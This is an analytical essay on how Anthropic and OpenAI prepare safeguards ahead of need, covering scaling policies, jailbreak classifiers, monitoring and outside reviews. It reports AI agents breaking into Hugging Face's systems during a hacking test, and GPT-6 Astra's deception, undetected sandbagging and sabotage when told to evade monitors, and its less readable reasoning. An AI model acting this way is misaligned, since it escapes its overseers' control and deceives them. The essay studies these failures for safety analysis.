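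Google DeepMind's plan starts from uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, whereas Anthropic's starts from uncertainty about how hard it will be to make safe. This gives Anthropic a different reason to fund slow research. If safety is easy, quick measures will be enough whenever AGI arrives. If it is hard and AGI comes late, slow research may be the only thing that works. If it is hard and AGI comes early, neither will be enough, and the remaining option is to slow or stop AI development. Anthropic allowed for this last case, saying it might support halting AI progress while research caught up if safety looked close to impossible.

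A pessimistic scenario might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, so a company can't simply wait to find out which one it is in. Anthropic therefore made what it called "a big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, including the ambitious reverse-engineering of whole networks that Shah and colleagues leave out of their plan. It hoped this would distinguish an aligned model from one that only appeared aligned in tests.

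The two research programmes otherwise overlap a good deal. Anthropic also worked on debate and other ways to supervise AI with AI. Its "process-oriented learning", which rewards a model for steps that people can follow rather than for results, resembles MONA. But Anthropic also studied how models generalise, part of the science of deep learning, which is one of the fields Shah and colleagues exclude.

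Anthropic wrote that a company must be able to "integrate the latest safety research into real systems as quickly as possible". This is similar to the anytime principle, but it concerns moving results into products rather than keeping safeguards in reserve. Anthropic also thought that safety methods might be extremely hard to plan in advance and would need repeated trial and correction. Its later *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from 2025, comes somewhat closer to the principle. It says a central challenge is to find "concrete technical work that can be done today" against future catastrophes. But research that someone can start today may still take years to produce a safeguard.

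### The original threshold policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does more to require readiness than its research strategy does. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL, if a model passed a capability threshold. At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

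Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that it had to move to the higher level of safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A company under such a rule has a strong reason to build safeguards early, since it may need them before its tests are conclusive.

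The policy also once had a numerical safety buffer, a sixfold increase in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. In an illustration in the current policy, effective computation grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last

12 × ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 10 months

and about five months if AI progress went twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because its tests couldn't support such precise predictions. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer at all. In March 2025 it also gave up a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It found that thresholds did not fall neatly into levels, and undertook to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

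### Building ASL-3 before it was needed

The policy had its clearest effect in 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, which its teams were already building. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which needed only ASL-2 because it was far enough below the threshold for significantly helping people with a basic scientific education with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon.

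According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that the model needed it. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start finding their faults. It activated them in May 2025 when it launched Claude Opus 4. By then it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and some outside testers had told it that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

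Anthropic therefore needed about three months to get from the decision to working safeguards, and at least seven from the start of building. If it had begun only when it became unsure about Opus 4, it would have had to hold the model back for months or release it with weaker protection. AI capabilities also advance further in seven months than they used to, since METR's measure now doubles about twice in that time.

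Constitutional classifiers were the main safeguard. Slower, more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and hired firms to look for other jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. When it found a new jailbreak, it aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. One method is to have a language model write many variations on the attack, then train a classifier to block them. This works best against attacks similar to the original. Anthropic could also exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking.

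To protect the model's weights, Anthropic required a second person's authorisation for sensitive actions, controlled which software ran on staff computers, and limited how fast data could leave its systems. The last measure works because weights are so large. In a hypothetical case where the weights fill a terabyte and a thief can send out only a megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

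Some of this preparation was incomplete. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers other kinds. In the month of the launch, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was a jailbreak available to many users, not theft by a few employees. That is plausible, but a standard is a weaker test of readiness if a company can revise it shortly before having to meet it.

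Acting on doubt was still the right choice, because tests become slower and less conclusive as a model approaches a threshold. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to learn how much its models helped with biology, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a company that waited for proof would only have results for its previous model.

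Anthropic also said it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and it could have gone back to ASL-2 if Opus 4 had turned out not to need ASL-3. The case therefore shows that a company can prepare a moderately priced safeguard in time, but not that it would prepare an expensive one.

### What the 2026 revisions changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds.

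| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend ASL-3-strength safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
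| AI with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage that leads to catastrophe | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Make a strong case that the AI won't commit such sabotage |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up major research | Explore stronger security, monitor internal AI work, test alignment and publish reviewed reports | Make a strong case covering misuse, theft, insiders and misalignment, probably with security near level 4 |

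So safeguards against chemical and biological misuse are the only ones Anthropic clearly plans to have running whenever a model needs them. It must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For misalignment and automated research, it plans reports, tests and projects, but doesn't make them conditions of a release.

The promise to delay is much narrower than before. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has a highly capable model, meaning one that passes the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that it is safe. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause, including in a close race against careless rivals, where the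 pressure to release early would be strongest.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic had also hoped that clear results showing a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were often unclear and governments moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it had imagined for later levels, such as security at RAND's level 5, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

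In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company won't keep, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and sees "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on decisions to release models. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

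The objection is mostly right about releases. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, only when their case relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks.

Anthropic did tighten its disclosure rules. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, and it must say when it has removed material from a public report. It requires outside review if a report on highly capable models omits important information. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand a review. These rules make a missing safeguard easier to notice, but they don't prevent Anthropic from releasing a model without it.

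The revision supports Rohin Shah's view that companies can drop their safety promises when they become inconvenient. However, Anthropic credits the promise it dropped with speeding up work on the classifiers by making safeguards a condition of launching models. It hopes public goals will create similar pressure, but missing a goal has fewer consequences than having to postpone a launch.

In July, Anthropic also clarified when a model passes the threshold for automated research. A model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also passes if the rate of AI progress has doubled or is expected to, plausibly due in large part to automation. If progress would have fallen to half its normal speed without AI tools but stayed normal with them, this wouldn't count under the July wording, although AI would account for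 half of the progress. The choice makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, but the company could already depend heavily on its models before any of them passed the threshold.

### The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The policy didn't require this, because none of its four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. But Anthropic had clarified on 2 April that it remained free to take measures the policy didn't require, such as pausing development.

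Anthropic had already built checks similar to those needed to decide who could use a whole model. In October 2024 it was developing a tiered access system, in which it would judge how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial the partner's intended use would be. By May 2025 it had a working version, which it used to exempt trusted customers from some of the classifiers' blocking.

But a blanket limit needs far less preparation than a wide release with safeguards that catch the few who misuse the model. Anthropic's roadmap still lists automated investigation of suspected cyberattacks as a goal for January 2027, at first for only some of its products, so the restriction probably substituted for safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic seems to have improvised the decision and prepared only part of what it needed to carry it out.

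That doesn't make it a poor decision, because a temporary restriction gives the company time to build better safeguards. But it also costs revenue and excludes some defenders who could have used the model to find flaws in their own systems. A cyber threshold with a matching access plan would have let Anthropic, its customers and governments prepare for the restriction.

### The bet on interpretability

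Interpretability is Anthropic's largest long-term bet, and in 2025 Amodei set a target for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The target is ambitious, and it is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Researchers can deliberately train flaws into a model and count how many they detect, but real flaws may be harder to detect than planted ones.

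Interpretability has at least become part of Anthropic's routine tests. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, which are its equivalent of Google's model cards, include evidence from interpretability. In 2023, the company was celebrating what it could explain in small language models.

The methods are still slow, however. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed or abandoned targets, includes a plan from February 2026 to use interpretability to add useful information to its alignment assessments. Anthropic was highly confident that it could carry out the rest of the plan but only moderately confident about the interpretability part. It warned that it might not be able to finish applying these techniques to a new frontier model before the model's release. Results that arrive after the release can improve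 the next model's training, but they can't help the company decide whether to release the current one.

Anthropic retired that plan in October. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. It had also used AI to check a sample of training data against the constitution, its public account of how Claude should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful, and the roadmap currently has no alignment goal with a date.

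Interpretability supplements Anthropic's other tests, but it still seems far from detecting most problems, and 2027 is less than a month away. If the target allows until the end of 2027, AI that speeds up research could still help to meet it. Meanwhile, the company has to judge its models with weaker methods.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic began practising those judgements before its rewritten policy required regular risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties the policy might later impose. They assessed the chance that Anthropic's deployed models would act against people in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and found the risk very low but not fully negligible. METR provided an outside review of the report.

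Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that a severe hidden misalignment affecting their behaviour generally is very unlikely. If such a misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It is more confident in the safeguards when it already knows about the misalignment, or when the misalignment appears only in particular contexts.

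In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted that the risk was low, but credited the models' limited capabilities more than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

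A simple formula shows why the source of the reassurance matters. Let c be the probability that a model could carry out catastrophic sabotage unnoticed if nothing stopped it, m the probability that it is misaligned enough to try, and f the probability that the safeguards fail. The risk is then roughly

c × m × f

Suppose c = 0.05, m = 0.1 and f = 0.4, so the risk is 0.2%. If the next model is much more capable and c rises to 0.8, the risk rises to 3.2%, even though the model's training and safeguards are no worse. To bring the risk back to 0.2%, the company would have to cut f to 0.025 or find much better evidence that the model was aligned. These numbers are invented, but METR's review suggests that Anthropic depends heavily on c staying low.

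The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote but did neither. METR made minor changes and clarifications in response to Anthropic's feedback on the draft, but did not change any of the conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, with much more access to unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply only once it concludes that a model has passed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has agreed to give embedded outside evaluators deeper access than such reviewers usually get, which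 may help settle similar disputes sooner.

### How ready is Anthropic?

Anthropic does well on pipeline fit, because classifiers, monitoring, vetted access and alignment tests all work with the way it already trains and runs Claude. Even interpretability is now part of the process. Completely isolated computer networks fit much less well, because working on them could slow researchers down considerably.

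Anthropic's record of advance preparation is strongest for chemical and biological misuse, and the company is getting faster at testing those safeguards. Between April and September 2026, it compared an automated attacker with people competing for rewards, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months. Such a system could remove much of the testing time from the deployment lag, though attackers with similar tools could save time too.

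Preparation against misalignment is less advanced. Anthropic practised writing risk reports before it needed them, but METR's findings suggest that the monitoring those reports describe isn't yet strong enough to rely on. By January 2027, the company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

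Timely activation is the hardest test, and Anthropic's own dates conflict on it. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It has since built prototypes to measure how much these networks would reduce productivity, but it put little of that effort into the physical security they would also need.

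Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, but this would cover only a small part of that gap. If automated research arrived in early 2027, the company would have to either work for months with security it considers unfinished or delay its models. It has promised to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are demonstrably safe.

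## Does OpenAI follow the same principle?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have stated an anytime principle. Its early strategy was to build AI that would do alignment research, and in 2025 it emphasized learning from the release of gradually stronger models. Its formal rules come closer, because they set a point by which safeguards must exist. In 2026 the company strengthened its protections within weeks when a model needed them, and shelved another model that did badly in alignment tests. But one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems while OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model.

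### From automated research to gradual release

In August 2022, *Our approach to alignment research* described OpenAI's first detailed plan, which was to train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research. The company knew of no method that would keep working however capable AI became, so it hoped to align a system just capable enough to make faster progress on the problem than people could. It admitted that this might be no easier than aligning AGI, because the weakest model able to help might already be dangerous.

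In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to carry out the plan, led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, starting by building an automated researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

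The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. GPT-4 learned from answers given by a model of about GPT-2's ability, which stood in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The researchers measured the share of the gap in performance that the student closed,

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is GPT-4's performance after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60%, the ceiling were 90% and the student scored 81%, the student would have closed 70% of the gap. On language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's level. It worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the judgement a reward model has to make.

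The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the other members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Automating safety research differs from having safeguards ready. A filter that engineers have built and tested can protect a model today, whereas an automated researcher can at best invent safeguards that someone still has to build and test. AI could finish slow research quickly, but the automated researcher first has to be capable and trustworthy enough to be much use. Like any fixed schedule, a four-year goal is risky because AGI might have arrived in the third year. Shah and colleagues also expect AI to do much of their safety research, but they treat automation as a way to speed up the work and not as its main aim.

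By March 2025, when it published *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It had once expected a single leap, which made it sensible to practise by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. Now it thought the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It also wanted several layers of defence, and methods that work better as models become more capable.

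This strategy depends on the same assumption of continuous progress as Google DeepMind's. But learning through release is close to the "observe and mitigate" policy that Shah and colleagues reject for severe harm. OpenAI deals with severe harm under separate rules.

### Which safeguards must exist, and when

The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from 2023 and which the company revised in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, there are two capability thresholds:

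- High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model.
- Critical: the model could open up new and unprecedented routes to severe harm. OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release.

A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

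Under these deadlines, a company can postpone the release of a High model if its safeguards are late. If safeguards for a Critical model are late, it has to stop or restrict its own work, which is much more expensive, so it has a stronger reason to prepare them early. But in 2025 OpenAI hadn't decided which safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, also objected that the company didn't clearly state how much assurance safeguards had to provide. Without that standard, OpenAI's leaders decide what is adequate.

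OpenAI also makes an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. This resembles Google DeepMind's exception for weak security at other companies and has the same drawback.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but three months later the company was rewriting it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds that OpenAI had mostly written in 2023. OpenAI has kept using the two levels during the rewrite.

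### Preparing on a precautionary basis

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold for biology. It first applied that rating in July, to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could significantly help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

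The protections included training the model to refuse, a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model that judged whether their content was dangerous. OpenAI could also suspend accounts. This chain of monitors resembles the one Shah and colleagues recommend, and it was running when the product launched. Anthropic had made much the same decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies acted while still uncertain, and neither had to delay its model for long to build a filter.

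OpenAI came closest to an anytime principle in December 2025, when it began to plan as though each new model might reach the High level in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). A company that assumes this doesn't have to wait for an alert before acting. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it strengthened its safeguards with each later launch, adding probes for GPT-5.6. It already had a working system to improve by the time a much more capable model appeared.

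### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was less prepared for a model that caused trouble during internal testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on an unreleased model, so no customer was involved.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had concentrated its monitoring on models that staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

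If that is right, OpenAI already had a suitable, tested safeguard but used it only where it expected danger, so the problem wasn't deployment lag. A measure can pass all three tests of readiness and still not help if someone has to recognise the risk before switching it on.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It isolated risky work from the internet so that a single break-in would not give a model access. It also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

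In the new monitor, probes first check all the text the model produces. They pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

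That could allow a model to continue for about an hour. The models that beat AISI's hardest cyber range took many hours, so an hour's delay might still leave time to interrupt a long attack. It would be too long to stop a model from copying a password or deleting a file.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Anthropic's cheapest filter against misuse seems to add less than 1%, but its task is easier because it doesn't have to investigate everything an agent does over hours of work. Monitoring for misalignment may therefore remain expensive enough to tempt a company to use it selectively, as OpenAI did before the incident.

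### GPT-6 Astra

Astra, a separate model, was OpenAI's first case at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. It released Astra 27 days later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and required monitoring whenever the model used tools |
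| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads remained paused until they met stricter security standards |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Work on Astra never stopped completely. The 2025 rules would have required a halt for a Critical model without specified safeguards, but OpenAI had specified and applied them by the time it confirmed the rating. This is a reasonable result, but a company that took longer to reach a formal decision could continue development for longer without breaking the rule. OpenAI reduced this problem by imposing stricter controls while it was still unsure of the rating.

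OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the company's rating on a test in which experts asked the model to attack a hardened web browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. AISI's later tests supported the rating.

The safeguards had to cover both users who wanted to attack someone and a model that might act without permission. Against misuse, OpenAI combined refusal training, classifiers and checks on accounts, and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one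 success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the company needed other layers.

OpenAI applied a version of its internal monitor to everyone using Astra with tools, to guard against misalignment. If the monitor flags an action, ChatGPT users may have to review it before the model continues. Tasks from software that calls the model directly are stopped instead. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

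OpenAI also turned the Hugging Face incident into a test. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra could still have a low failure rate, because even 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Six days after release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

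OpenAI put Astra's safeguards together in 27 days, while Anthropic took about three months after its decision to put its ASL-3 protections into use. But OpenAI was building on months of work on classifiers for earlier models. The security changes are a better comparison because OpenAI had much less to build on. They caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### When delay was the safeguard

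Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The company had released its best-aligned model so far less than four weeks earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said Astra had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, Astra was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

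This seems to be the kind of abrupt change in a model's inclinations that Rohin Shah had warned about. Monitors can limit the damage from a deceptive model, but no one can quickly retrain it to be honest and be sure the retraining worked. In effect, OpenAI made up for this missing mitigation by holding the model back, which needs no preparation.

Delay only worked because the tests found the problem. It also did not protect OpenAI's own staff and systems, though since GPT-6.2 Astra the company has required alignment tests before it uses such models widely itself. The delay was short, as OpenAI released Astra, a later model, on 17 November, seven weeks after the report. Even so, it is one of the clearest examples of a company giving up a planned release for safety, and better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than safeguards that require little sacrifice.

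EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's capabilities and safeguards in each of these areas.

The day after that release, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides them into three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When staff start to use a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. When the public gets access, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, adds that work stops automatically if a model in training reaches the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of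 an instruction. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and give the instruction.

OpenAI says in the same account that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes moving some checks even earlier, by requiring developers to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this isn't yet a condition it has to meet. In November it also invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company and evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

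### Losing a safeguard that already worked

Developers also have to avoid damaging the safeguards they have. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to mention anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

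Reports about Astra's design had already caused alarm. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can think only so far in one step of computation, and has to write down intermediate results to go further. If a plan takes 100 successive operations, a model that can do ten per step would leave about ten notes for a monitor to read, while one that can do 50 would leave two. Recurrent depth, which Astra reportedly uses, allows more thinking in each step. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the reports are true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

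In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must try to keep models' reasoning readable so they can look for scheming and deception. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the essay directly, but Pachocki told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. He and Dragan had both signed Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" and, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, asked developers to report changes of this kind. OpenAI did report the loss of readability, but it released the model anyway.

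Architecture may be only part of the cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that models reason better without writing anything down when their pretraining makes them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models get more intelligent.

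A company can reject an opaque architecture and accept somewhat worse performance, but it can't so easily avoid an effect of better pretraining, because better pretraining is much of what it is paying for. Google DeepMind faces the same problem. Its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes the company's research as a way to keep reasoning readable for longer than it otherwise would be, which suggests that the company doesn't expect to keep it readable indefinitely.

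The loss also weakens the evidence that Astra is better aligned, because a monitor may miss more misbehaviour when a model can keep more out of its reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them. If the monitor flagged Astra in 40 tasks, Astra could have misbehaved in 50 and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved in 100 and been caught at half the rate. Monitors that also check a model's actions make the second explanation less likely, and Astra did better in other tests too.

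OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, praises the card's openness but argues that it plays down how much the company has lost. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this concern. If the next version of a model can be more deceptive than the last, a company needs a second layer that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI's probes and its checks on actions could provide some of that protection, and the company says it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

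### OpenAI on the three tests

Most of OpenAI's measures fit its pipeline well, since refusal training, probes, classifiers and restricted access are routine parts of how it builds and releases models. Isolated research environments fit less easily, because the company had to redesign some of its infrastructure and suspend work while it did so. Readable reasoning used to fit perfectly but is becoming a worse match for the models OpenAI now trains.

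OpenAI has prepared best for misuse. It had biological safeguards running before it was sure it needed them, and spent months improving its cyber safeguards before Astra. It prepared much less for misaligned behaviour during development, and made its largest changes only after the Hugging Face incident. The next gap may be in AI self-improvement, where GPT-6.2 Astra is already at the High level. OpenAI's 2025 definition of the Critical level includes fully automated AI research, and a model at that level would need safeguards while still in development. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and OpenAI wants global standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. International coordination and global standards would take time to arrange, and no company can put either in place alone at short notice.

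OpenAI has shown that it can extend existing safeguards to a new model in about four weeks and hold back a release when they aren't enough. Its main failure to activate safeguards in time was leaving a monitor off because nobody expected to need it. Monitoring every use of tools by its strongest models addresses this directly, as long as OpenAI keeps using the extra 20% of computing power this takes, even when it is scarce.
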